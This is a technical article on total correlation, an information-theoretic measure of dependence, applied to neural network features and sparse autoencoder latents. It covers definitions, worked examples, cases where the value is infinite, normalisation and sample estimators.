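# Total correlation as a test of whether neural network features are independent, and as a penalty to make them interpretable

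## What total correlation is and why independent features were thought desirable

In information theory, total correlation measures how far a set of random variables is from statistical independence. It equals the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Watanabe introduced it in 1960, and it is also called multi-information or multivariate constraint. In work on neural networks, the variables are usually features, which are quantities that researchers read from a network's internal state and propose as units for explaining what the network computes. Researchers became interested in independent features because of an older idea in neuroscience that a representation with independent parts is easier to learn from and to understand.

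### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each position in the input (in a language model, each word or word fragment), each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Each coordinate of that vector is a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input, which makes them easier to interpret, but many respond to several unrelated properties.

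Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this by treating features as directions in the space of activations. An activation h is then a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value on the present input. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, and reading off one feature picks up some of the others. The cost is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case: two on-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that the first is on, −1 that the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, which for independent features of probability p happens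 on a fraction p² of inputs.

Nobody knows a trained network's directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates them from a large collection of activations. It first computes a long code z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, and the coordinates of z are the latents. Training makes the squared error between h and ĥ small while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most latents at zero. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are live. No term in this basic method measures how strongly the latents depend on one another.

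### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

The entropy of a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

the average uncertainty about its value. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An on-off feature that is on for one input in a hundred has only 0.08 bits, so sparse features carry little entropy each, and any dependence between two of them is small in absolute terms as well.

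The joint entropy H(X, Y) applies the same formula to the pairs (x, y). It equals H(X) + H(Y) if the variables are independent and is smaller otherwise, because knowing one then removes some of the uncertainty about the other. The shortfall is the mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). Total correlation extends the subtraction to n variables:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

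In terms of data compression, total correlation is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the variables separately instead of jointly.

Total correlation can also be written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p be the joint distribution and let q be the product of the marginals, which is the distribution the variables would have if each kept its own frequencies but all were independent. The divergence from q to p is the average, under p, of log(p/q). Averaging log p gives minus the joint entropy. Since log q is a sum of one term per variable, averaging it gives minus the sum of the separate entropies. The divergence is therefore the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which is the total correlation. *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) works out both forms, including for variables that are not discrete.

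The second form explains why zero means independence. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = q/p and averaging under p gives

−TC = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the combinations that actually occur. So total correlation is never negative, and it reaches zero only if q = p for every combination of values, which is what independence means.

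Total correlation can be built up one variable at a time. Austin shows that it equals I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + …, where each term is the information that a new variable shares with all the earlier ones. Adding a variable can therefore never lower the total. For n copies of one fair coin, the total correlation is n − 1 bits. This is the baseline case in dit's *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for an information-theory software package. A total correlation of 5 bits is therefore large for six coins but very small for a million latents.

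Austin proves that if each Yᵢ is a function of Xᵢ alone, the total correlation of the Ys is at most that of the Xs. If each function is invertible, the inequality also holds in reverse, so the two are equal. Changing units, flipping a sign or taking cubes therefore does not change total correlation. A ReLU applied to each variable is not invertible, so it may lower total correlation but cannot raise it.

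Mixing variables can change their total correlation. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) gives the rule for independent variables that pass through a linear map: the new total correlation is the sum of the new separate entropies, minus the sum of the old ones, minus a term for how much the map stretches volume. For a rotation, the volume term is zero. For example, the two coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a unit square are independent. Rotating the square by 45 degrees keeps the shape of the cloud of points but gives each coordinate a triangular distribution. Each coordinate's entropy rises from zero to 0.153 nats, so the total correlation rises from zero to 0.307 nats. Total correlation is therefore a property of the chosen variables, not of the activation space itself, which is why methods such as independent component analysis can search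 for axes that make it small.

### Two worked examples

Variables can have positive total correlation even when every pair of them is independent. For example, let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The four possible outcomes (X, Y, Z) are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Any two of the bits take all four combinations equally often, so every pair is independent and has zero mutual information. But any two bits determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits, while the separate entropies sum to 3 bits. The total correlation is the difference, 1 bit.

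Austin gives a general version in which n numbers between 0 and p − 1 are uniformly random apart from the rule that they sum to zero modulo p. Any n − 1 of them are independent and the total correlation of all n is log p. With p = 2 and n = 100, someone who checked every pair, every triple and every group of 99 would find nothing, and the full set would still hold 1 bit of dependence. Total correlation includes such higher-order structure in principle, whereas a table of pairwise scores leaves it out. (Other measures, such as dual total correlation, weight it differently.)

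For Gaussian variables everything reduces to correlations. A Gaussian vector of length n with covariance matrix Σ has entropy ½ log((2πe)ⁿ det Σ), and each coordinate with variance σᵢ² has entropy ½ log(2πe σᵢ²). As *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) sets out step by step, the factors of 2πe cancel in the subtraction. What remains, once each variable has unit variance, is

TC = −½ log det R,

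with R the correlation matrix. For two variables with correlation ρ the determinant is 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 gives −½ ln 0.75 = 0.144 nats, or 0.208 bits. A correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.005 nats and one of 0.9 gives 0.83. With three variables and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the determinant is exactly one half and the total correlation is 0.347 nats, which is less than three times the value for one pair, since the pairs share part of the same dependence.

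Small correlations add up across many variables. If a thousand Gaussian variables each have a correlation of 0.01 with every other, their total correlation is about 3.8 nats, although the mutual information between any two is only about 0.00005 nats.

Statisticians have long used the formula to test whether all the coordinates of Gaussian samples are independent. *Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant* (2026) notes that the likelihood-ratio statistic for this test is a multiple of −log det of the sample correlation matrix. For non-Gaussian variables, the formula can be badly wrong. The three exclusive-or bits have the identity as their correlation matrix, so the formula gives a total correlation of zero, but the true value is 1 bit.

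### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

Writers on neural networks use "independent" loosely and tend to confuse three different properties. Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, which doesn't depend on any data. Two values are uncorrelated over a given set of inputs if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are independent if the whole distribution of one stays the same whatever value the other takes. Independence implies zero correlation for values with finite variance. No other implication among the three properties holds in general, as four small cases show.

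| Case | Directions orthogonal? | Values uncorrelated? | Values independent? | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fair coin copied onto two neurons | yes | no | no | 1 bit |
| Two separate fair coins, stored along directions 60° apart | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Uniform square turned by 45°, read along the two axes | yes | yes | no | 0.44 bits |
| Exclusive-or triple on three neurons | yes | yes | in pairs only | 1 bit |

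Part of the confusion comes from the word "independent". *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) says that features with orthogonal directions can be "read out independently", in the sense that reading one picks up no interference from another. The two neurons that copy the same coin pass this test even though they are statistically dependent.

Independent features can look dependent when measured by projection, as the second row of the table shows. The coins are independent, but readings taken by projecting the activation onto the two overlapping directions are not, because each reading contains some of the other coin. The one-number code h = f₁ − f₂ is the extreme case. With fair coins for f₁ and f₂, the reading along one direction is h and the reading along the other is −h. Each reading determines the other, so their total correlation is 1.5 bits, although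 the total correlation of the coins themselves is zero.

The angles between features aren't even a rough guide to their statistical dependence either. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that always switched on and off together, and found that the networks tended to place these features at right angles to each other. With two groups of ten linked features and only ten dimensions, features in the same group were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between groups. When there were too few dimensions for this, linked features ended up side by side. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used word occurrences from internet text instead of artificial features. They found arrangements that reflected which words occur together, so that the overlap between active features helped the reconstruction. Features at right angles can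 therefore be strongly dependent, and in Elhage and colleagues' experiments the dependence led to the right angles.

In high dimensions, directions can also be nearly orthogonal by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, draws feature directions at random and finds that they are almost orthogonal before any correction when the dimension is large. The typical cosine between two random directions shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension, and is about 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions. The near-orthogonality of a dictionary's directions is therefore almost no evidence that its latents fire independently.

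### Why independence seemed worth having

The wish for independent features is older than modern neural networks. In the 1950s the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow, drawing on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, proposed that the senses recode their input so as to reduce its redundancy. Shannon's redundancy is the gap between the entropy that a channel could carry and the entropy of the messages it does carry. For n signals with k levels each it splits into two parts:

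n log k − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ (log k − H(Xᵢ)) + TC(X₁, …, Xₙ).

The sum on the right is the redundancy that comes from signals using some levels more than others. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, calls this redundancy manifest because it is easy to find by watching one signal at a time. The total correlation is what he calls hidden redundancy, and finding all of it would require knowing how often every possible combination of levels across the signals occurs.

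By then Barlow had given up half of the original idea. He and Attneave had stressed compression as a way to save neurons, but the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons. Compressed codes also keep many neurons active at once, which makes it hard to count how often any particular thing has happened. He kept the other half, the case against hidden redundancy. If the elements of a code are independent, the frequency with which any of them occur together is the product of their individual frequencies. For example, if two features are each on for one input in a thousand, independence predicts that both will be on once in a million inputs. If both are on once in five thousand, there is an association to learn. Independence also reduces the numbers needed to describe the joint frequencies of 100 on-off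 features from 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 to 100.

Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that independent elements make it possible to form associations with logical combinations of the elements as well as with single ones. Machine learning researchers took up the idea under the name of factorial codes. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* describes units that each adjust to become hard to predict, with the aim that each will represent an "abstract concept" independent of the others. Sparse coding, the ancestor of sparse autoencoders, also assumes independence. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* interprets its penalty, a sum of one term per coefficient, as a prior under which images are mixtures of components with independent amplitudes. This assumption about how the data arise does not force the fitted coefficients to be independent, so their independence has to be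 measured.

Interpretability researchers also want independent features, but in a different sense. People can understand a network with millions of features only if they can study the features a few at a time. Elhage and colleagues therefore hypothesise that activations break down into "independently understandable features", where the meaning of one does not depend on the value of another. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a similar requirement, independent additivity, under which understanding each feature separately should amount to understanding them together. Both ideas concern how features can be understood, not their probabilities. For example, fur and ears occur together in photographs, so detectors for them are strongly dependent, but each is easy to explain without the other. It is a conjecture that statistically independent features can be understood separately,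 and Barlow doubted that Shannon's redundancy was the right measure even for the brain. He pointed out that negative correlations between elements add to redundancy but also reduce the elements' overlap, which makes counting more accurate.

To test the conjecture, researchers need a reliable way to measure total correlation for the features of a large network, which may number in the millions and are mostly zero. They also need to find out whether features become easier to interpret when a method lowers their total correlation.

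## Choosing the features to measure and making sure the quantity is finite

Total correlation depends on a list of variables and a distribution of inputs, so anyone who measures it has to choose both first. They also have to check that it is finite, because it is infinite for many natural choices of features inside a neural network.

### Which variables

Neurons are the simplest features to measure. The layer fixes their number and axes, so two people who study the same layer measure the same features. But when neurons respond to several unrelated properties, the dependence between them is hard to interpret. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds linear directions, usually no more of them than the layer has dimensions. Since ICA searches for directions with little dependence between them, a fair measurement uses text that was not used to find them.

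Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many latents it has, and the latents it learns vary from run to run. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews evidence that features split differently across dictionary widths and random seeds, and that specific latents absorb general ones. For example, a latent for punctuation may split into one for commas and one for full stops, which are dependent because they never fire at the same position. A measured total correlation therefore describes one trained dictionary, and repeating the measurement on dictionaries trained with a few different seeds shows how much the value varies by chance.

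A feature can also be a subspace of several dimensions, treated as a single variable. If the n coordinates fall into blocks B₁, …, B_K, rearranging the entropies gives

TC(all coordinates) = TC(B₁, …, B_K) + TC(inside B₁) + … + TC(inside B_K).

No term is negative, so grouping coordinates into blocks either lowers the total correlation or leaves it unchanged, as *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) also shows. A lower total correlation between subspaces than between latents is therefore not evidence that the subspaces are better units.

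### Which text

The choice of text can create dependence between features that are otherwise independent. For example, two features might fire only on computer code, each on 10% of its tokens (words or word fragments) and independently of the other. Their mutual information is zero in a corpus of pure code, and also in a corpus without code, where both are always off.

Now let half of the tokens be code. Each feature fires on 5% of all tokens, so independence would predict that both fire on 0.25%. In fact both fire on 1% of the code tokens, which is 0.5% of the total. Summing over the four combinations gives

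I = 0.005 log₂(0.005/0.0025) + 2 × 0.045 log₂(0.045/0.0475) + 0.905 log₂(0.905/0.9025) ≈ 0.0016 bits.

The features have become dependent because seeing one fire reveals that the text is code, which makes the other more likely to fire. If only a tenth of the tokens are code, the total correlation is 0.0021 bits.

These small amounts add up across many features. Let C be the kind of text. For any set of features, the total correlation equals the average total correlation within each kind of text, plus the sum of the separate I(Xᵢ; C), minus I(X₁, …, Xₙ; C). In the half-code corpus, each code feature shares about 0.052 bits with C, so the separate terms for a thousand such features sum to about 52 bits. Together the features identify C almost perfectly, so the joint term is about 1 bit. Their total correlation is therefore about 52 − 1 = 51 bits, all from the mixture of documents.

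A useful report of the measurement therefore includes the name of the corpus and the value within each main kind of text. The corpus also affects how often features fire. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained sparse image features on 100 classes of photographs and ran them on other image datasets. The fraction of non-zero features varied between datasets.

### When the value is infinite

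A continuous feature has infinite entropy because specifying its exact value takes infinitely many digits. Total correlation, the sum of the features' entropies minus their joint entropy, can still be finite because the infinities can cancel. If n features are rounded to a grid of width ε, each feature's entropy grows like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, so the sum grows like n log(1/ε). When the features have a joint density, their joint entropy grows at the same rate, and total correlation approaches a finite value. But if the features can only vary along m < n dimensions, their joint entropy grows like m log(1/ε), so total correlation grows like (n − m) log(1/ε) and becomes infinite in the limit.

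*Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) proves the two-variable case, that mutual information is infinite whenever the joint dimension is less than the sum of the separate dimensions. One of its examples is a point distributed uniformly on the unit circle. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an ordinary density, but either one determines the other up to a sign, so their mutual information is infinite. Adding the coordinates' entropies (0.45 nats each) and subtracting the circle's one-dimensional entropy (1.84 nats) ignores the missing dimension and gives −0.93 nats. Rahimzamani, Asnani and colleagues warn in *Estimators for Multivariate Information Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2018) that estimators assuming a joint density can return strongly negative values when there is none.

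Language models can have the same problem. Many use layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of an activation vector's coordinates from each coordinate. The coordinates then sum to zero, so all but one of them determine the last. If we treat the coordinates as continuous variables, their total correlation right after this step is infinite, whatever the model has learned.

Sparse autoencoders have more latents than the activation has dimensions, and the total correlation of the latents is infinite if too many are active at once. If the activation has d dimensions and more than d latents are active together, their values are confined to a surface of at most d dimensions. This makes the total correlation infinite even if it happens on only a tiny fraction of tokens. A dictionary of 16,384 latents on a 768-dimensional activation is certain to have this problem if more than 4.7% of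 its latents are active on average. With 64 active latents the problem doesn't arise, but the total correlation can still be infinite for other reasons, for example if two latents have parallel encoder directions.

A network without noise computes its activations deterministically, which causes a related difficulty. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that with strictly increasing nonlinearities such as tanh, the mutual information between the network's input and a hidden layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for almost all weights, so training does not change it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to networks with leaky-ReLU activations, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them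 with zero.

Text is discrete, so the total correlation between a language model's features is finite in principle, but it can be just as uninformative. For example, suppose a sample has a million tokens in different contexts, and each of 4,096 neurons takes a different value on every token. Each neuron's value then identifies the token, so each neuron has an entropy of log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93 bits, and their joint entropy is the same. The total correlation of the sample is therefore 4,095 × 19.93, or about 82,000 bits, and a network with random weights would give the same figure.

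### Latents that are mostly zero

Real-valued latents pose a further problem because they are exactly zero on most tokens. A probability density gives any single point zero probability, so it can't describe such a latent. As Rahimzamani and colleagues point out, the output of a ReLU neuron is a mixture, with some probability exactly at zero and the rest spread over positive values. Its differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, does not exist.

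Kuang and colleagues solve this by changing the base measure, the yardstick against which a density is defined. Theirs gives weight 1 to the point zero and the usual weight to lengths. For a latent z that is positive with probability p, the entropy becomes

H(z) = H(s) + p · h(z | z > 0),

where s records whether the latent is on or off and h is the differential entropy of its value when it is on. They show that total correlation is still the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, provided that every term uses this measure.

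The same split applies to the joint entropy. Let S be the set of latents that are active on a token. Then

TC(z) = TC(s) + [Σ pᵢ h(zᵢ | zᵢ > 0) − Σ P(S) h(z_S | S)],

where the last sum runs over all possible active sets. The first term is the dependence in which latents fire, and the bracket is the further dependence in how strongly they fire. The bracket is never negative, and any infinity comes from it.

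Entropies under the mixed measure depend on units. If a latent fires on 1 token in 256 and its active values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, its entropy is 0.037 + 0.006 = 0.043 bits. Multiplying the values by ten adds 0.013 bits to both this entropy and the joint entropy, so the total correlation stays the same. If the units are large enough, the numerical values become so small that the separate entropies are negative. Their sum is therefore not an upper limit on the total correlation, although it would be for discrete variables.

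### Adding noise, binning and reducing to on/off

To get a finite and meaningful number, researchers commonly add a little random noise to each feature, sort its values into bins, or record only whether it is on. Each method changes every feature separately, so it can lower total correlation but never raise it. The result is a lower bound on the value for the original features, and how close it comes depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

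Adding noise makes the value finite because it spreads the features over all dimensions. For example, two identical copies of a Gaussian feature with variance 1 have infinite mutual information. Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to each copy reduces this to 2.8 bits. Noise of variance 0.0001 gives 6.1 bits, and every further hundredfold reduction adds 3.3 bits. Noise has much less effect when the features are related but not exactly. For a correlation of 0.5, noise of variance 0.01 lowers the mutual information from 0.208 to 0.203 bits. A value that keeps rising as the noise shrinks therefore suggests an exact relation between features.

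Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, show that the noise level can strongly affect the estimated dependence. They trained autoencoders that compress each input to a single number and measured the dependence between the input and that number. Without noise, their estimates grew without bound during training. They then treated the number as the mean of a narrow Gaussian and varied the Gaussian's variance. On their scale, which is not in bits, 1 means independence.

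| Noise variance | Dependence, two-dimensional toy data | Dependence, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 520 | 782 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.85 | 1.84 |

At noise variances of 10⁻⁴ and above, the two datasets give almost the same estimate, although one consists of points in a plane and the other of images. The estimate depends far more on the noise variance and the feature's dimension than on the data. The noise also has to be added to the feature itself. When Hu and Príncipe appended random numbers to the input instead, the estimate stayed at about 1,508, the same as with no noise.

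One way to choose the noise level is to test how much noise the network can take before its accuracy falls. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside a classifier of handwritten digits. It made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Differences between activations much smaller than 0.1 evidently did not matter for this classifier's accuracy, so a measurement can reasonably ignore them. Features should be scaled to a common variance before the noise is added, since equal noise obscures a feature with low variance more than one with high variance.

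Binning has a similar free setting, the bin size. With m bins and n neurons, the joint entropy is at most n log m, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes, and larger bins merge more states. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed earlier measurements of a network on 4,096 inputs with several bin sizes. With small bins, the estimated mutual information settled at the entropy of the input, about 8.3 nats. With larger bins, it rose and fell during training, although the true value was constant. They found that the binned quantity tracks how tightly activations cluster, which is informative but is not the mutual information it was meant to estimate. For sparse latents, zero needs its own bin, or weak activations will count as no activation.

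Reducing each latent to on or off removes the need for a grid or a noise level. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) counts a latent as on if its value is above zero. Neurons and ICA components often have no natural zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), which studies the components that move information between positions, splits each head's signal at its median, so every head counts as on for half of the examples. For two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5, splitting at the median reduces the total correlation from 0.208 bits to 0.082. On/off values also omit how strongly a latent fires, so two latents that always fire together get the same score whether their values are equal or unrelated.

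For sparse latents, on/off total correlation is the best starting point because it is finite and only a threshold needs tuning. If strengths matter, the bracket in the formula above can be reported separately, at two or more noise levels. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) proposes an estimator that handles the lump at zero directly and did better in its experiments than adding noise or binning. But it can't make an infinite value finite, and estimating from limited samples introduces further errors.

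### How large the value can be for on/off latents

For n on/off variables, total correlation is at most n − 1 bits, as *Information integration from distributed threshold-based interactions* (2016) notes. Copies of one fair coin reach this limit, but sparse latents have a much lower one. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest separate entropy, so

TC ≤ Σ H(Xᵢ) − max H(Xᵢ).

Consider 16,384 latents that each fire on 1 token in 256. The entropy of one latent is

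(1/256) × 8 + (255/256) × log₂(256/255) ≈ 0.0369 bits,

and the sum over all latents is about 604 bits. Subtracting a single latent's 0.04 bits makes no practical difference, so the cap is 604 bits, not 16,383. A total correlation of 300 bits would be tiny against the general limit but is half of what these latents could have.

On average, 64 of these latents are active per token. Many sparse autoencoders fix the number by keeping only the k largest latents on each token (Top-K), as *PolySAE* (2026) does. If exactly 64 must be active, the latents can't be independent. Their joint entropy is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 64 latents out of 16,384, or about 599.8 bits. Subtracting this from the sum of their individual entropies, 604.1 bits, gives a total correlation of at least 4.3 bits.

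If the latents fired independently, exactly 64 would be active on about 1 token in 20. Restricting independent latents to those tokens produces the 4.3 bits of total correlation, since log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3. For sparse codes the amount is close to ½ log₂(2πk), where k is the number of active latents, so it rises by 1 bit when k quadruples and hardly depends on the size of the dictionary.

Pairwise scores would miss most of this forced dependence. The rule gives any two latents a correlation of only −1/16,383, and the mutual information of all 134 million pairs adds up to about 0.36 bits. The rule also slightly lowers the maximum total correlation. The most dependent arrangement it allows has 256 fixed groups of 64 latents, with one group on at a time, which gives a joint entropy of 8 bits and a total correlation of 596 bits. The total correlation of this dictionary can therefore range from 4.3 to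 596 bits, and a measured value of 5 bits would be close to the minimum.

### Normalising the value

A larger dictionary usually has a larger total correlation, so comparisons need a common scale. For two variables, *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) lists mutual information divided by either entropy or by their sum. *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) divides by the smaller or the larger entropy. For many on/off latents, the natural counterpart is the share of the cap,

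TC / (Σ H(Xᵢ) − max H(Xᵢ)),

which runs from 0 for independent latents to 1 when any one latent determines all the others. With two variables it is the mutual information divided by the smaller entropy. The other simple option is to divide by the number of latents.

The two options can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a second dictionary has twice as many latents as the first but the same number active, and both have a total correlation of 60 bits.

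| | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of each latent | 1 in 256 | 1 in 512 |
| Cap | 604 bits | 668 bits |
| Forced by exactly 64 active | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 60 bits, per latent | 0.0037 bits | 0.0018 bits |
| 60 bits, as share of the cap | 9.9% | 9.0% |

Measured per latent, the wider dictionary looks half as dependent, mainly because its latents fire half as often and so have less entropy to share. Dividing the total correlation by its cap corrects for this. It also ignores latents that never fire, since they add nothing to either quantity. Dividing by the number of latents would count them, and so would understate the dependence in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet almost threefold, because only about 12 million of its latents are live.

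Neither option makes a sample of latents comparable with a whole dictionary. In the half-code corpus, the total correlation of two code features is 0.6% of its cap, but for a thousand such features it is 18% of the cap. On average, total correlation per latent never falls as a random sample grows, because each added latent can share information with all the others.

Comparisons of whole dictionaries of on/off latents should therefore use the same corpus and threshold, and report total correlation both in bits and as a share of its cap, along with the amount forced by any limit on active latents. Samples from different dictionaries should contain equal numbers of live latents with similar firing rates. For real-valued features, total correlation has no finite cap in general, so bits per feature is a better scale. Those comparisons should use equal numbers of features and the same noise level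 after scaling the features to unit variance.

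## Estimating total correlation from samples

Nobody knows the joint distribution of a network's features, so researchers estimate total correlation from a sample of N tokens. The entropy of each separate feature is easy to estimate. A latent that fires on 1 token in 256 fires about 3,900 times in a million tokens, which is enough to estimate its firing rate to within about 2%. The joint entropy is much harder to estimate, because the number of possible patterns doubles with every on/off feature. Different estimators make different assumptions about the joint distribution to get around this, and they fail in different ways.

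### Counting patterns

For on/off latents, the most direct method is to record which latents are active on each token, count how often each pattern occurs, and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. This method requires no assumptions about the form of the dependence, but it needs many more tokens than there are patterns with a realistic chance of occurring.

A sample of N tokens contains at most N different patterns, so the joint entropy estimated by counting them cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 19.9 bits for a million tokens. Take the dictionary of 16,384 latents from the previous section, each firing on 1 token in 256, and suppose they are independent. Their entropies sum to 604 bits, which is also their joint entropy, so their total correlation is zero. But almost certainly no pattern repeats in a million tokens, so counting gives a joint entropy of 19.9 bits and a total correlation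 of about 584 bits. That is 97% of the maximum for these latents, so they look almost completely dependent even though they are independent.

This failure is easy to recognise. Nearly every pattern occurs exactly once, and each doubling of the sample lowers the estimate by 1 bit.

Counting works well for small groups of features. With K possible patterns and N samples, the entropy estimated from counts is too low by about (K − 1)/2N nats, so the total correlation of n on/off features comes out too high by about (2ⁿ − 1 − n)/2N nats. For ten features and a million tokens, the error is 0.0005 nats. For 20 features, there are about as many possible patterns as tokens, and the error reaches 0.5 nats. The error is smaller for sparse features, since most of their patterns practically never occur. Subtracting the estimated error helps, but Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating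 Mutual Information*, warn that this first correction is often not enough.

### The Gaussian formula

If the features are jointly Gaussian, estimating total correlation requires only their n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations instead of the 2ⁿ pattern frequencies. The estimate is −½ log det R̂, where R̂ is the sample correlation matrix. With n or fewer samples, R̂ is singular and the estimate is infinite.

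With more samples than features, the estimate is finite but too high, because chance correlations count as dependence. For independent Gaussian features, −N log det R̂ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per pair of features. Its mean is n(n − 1)/2, so the estimated total correlation averages about n(n − 1)/(4N) nats when the true value is zero. *Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant* describes the likelihood-ratio test based on this distribution.

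In the earlier example of 1,000 Gaussian features, where every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the true total correlation is 3.8 nats. With 10,000 samples, this bias is 1,000 × 999/40,000, or about 25 nats, so the formula returns about 29. Adding up the mutual information of all 499,500 pairs also gives about 25 nats, even with the exact correlations. The two figures match by coincidence, since the bias comes from the sample size and the pairwise sum is large because it counts the same shared dependence many times.

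For Gaussian data the bias is easy to remove. A sample of correlated Gaussians is a linear transformation of a sample of independent ones, and the transformation changes log det R̂ and log det R by the same amount on average, so the bias does not depend on the true correlations. Measuring it on independent data of the same size and subtracting it leaves 3.8 nats in this example, with a random error of about 0.1. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013) gives a correction of this kind for covariance matrices with no more dimensions than samples.

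Non-Gaussian data cause a worse problem, which more samples don't solve. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, disproved Kraskov and colleagues' claim that the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound for any distribution. In their counterexample, two features both equal one fixed value on a fraction 1 − ε of samples and otherwise take independent values near a second one. If ε is 0.01 and the correlation is 0.99, the formula gives 1.96 nats, but the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. Sparse latents are very similar to these features, since they are zero on most tokens. The formula can also give a value that is far too low, as it does for the exclusive-or bits.

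The bound does hold if each feature has a Gaussian distribution on its own. Researchers can ensure this for continuous features by replacing each value with the Gaussian quantile of its rank, which leaves total correlation unchanged. This doesn't work for sparse latents, because they are zero on so many tokens and those values tie in rank.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by using distances between samples. For m continuous features, their method works as follows:

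1. Scale the features to a common variance and choose a small whole number k.
2. For each token, find the distance d to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two tokens is their largest difference in any one feature.
3. For each feature i, count the tokens whose value lies within d of this token's value. Call the count nᵢ, including the token itself.
4. Average over all tokens and compute

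TC ≈ ψ(k) + (m − 1)ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n₁) + … + ψ(n_m)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. If the features are strongly dependent, tokens that are close in one feature are usually close in the others, so the counts stay small and the estimate is large. If the features are independent, tokens that are close in one feature mostly differ in the others, so the distance d must be larger to include k neighbours, and the counts rise.

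The method assumes that samples are independent, that the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood, and that no two values are equal. Kraskov and colleagues add noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to break ties, and they recommend taking logarithms of very skewed features. A k of 2 to 4 usually balances random against systematic error, but a test for independence can use a much larger k. In their simulations, the estimate averaged zero for independent variables with every distribution they tried, though they had not proved this result.

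They also applied two versions of the estimator to eight signals that ICA had extracted from a recording of a pregnant woman's and her fetus's heartbeats. The estimated total correlation was 1.78 nats with one version and 2.26 nats with the other. Further rotations to reduce the dependence lowered these estimates to 1.16 and 1.62 nats. The two estimates differ by almost half a nat both before and after the rotations, but the reductions are nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.64 nats. Comparing two sets of features with the same estimator can therefore be more reliable than either estimate by itself.

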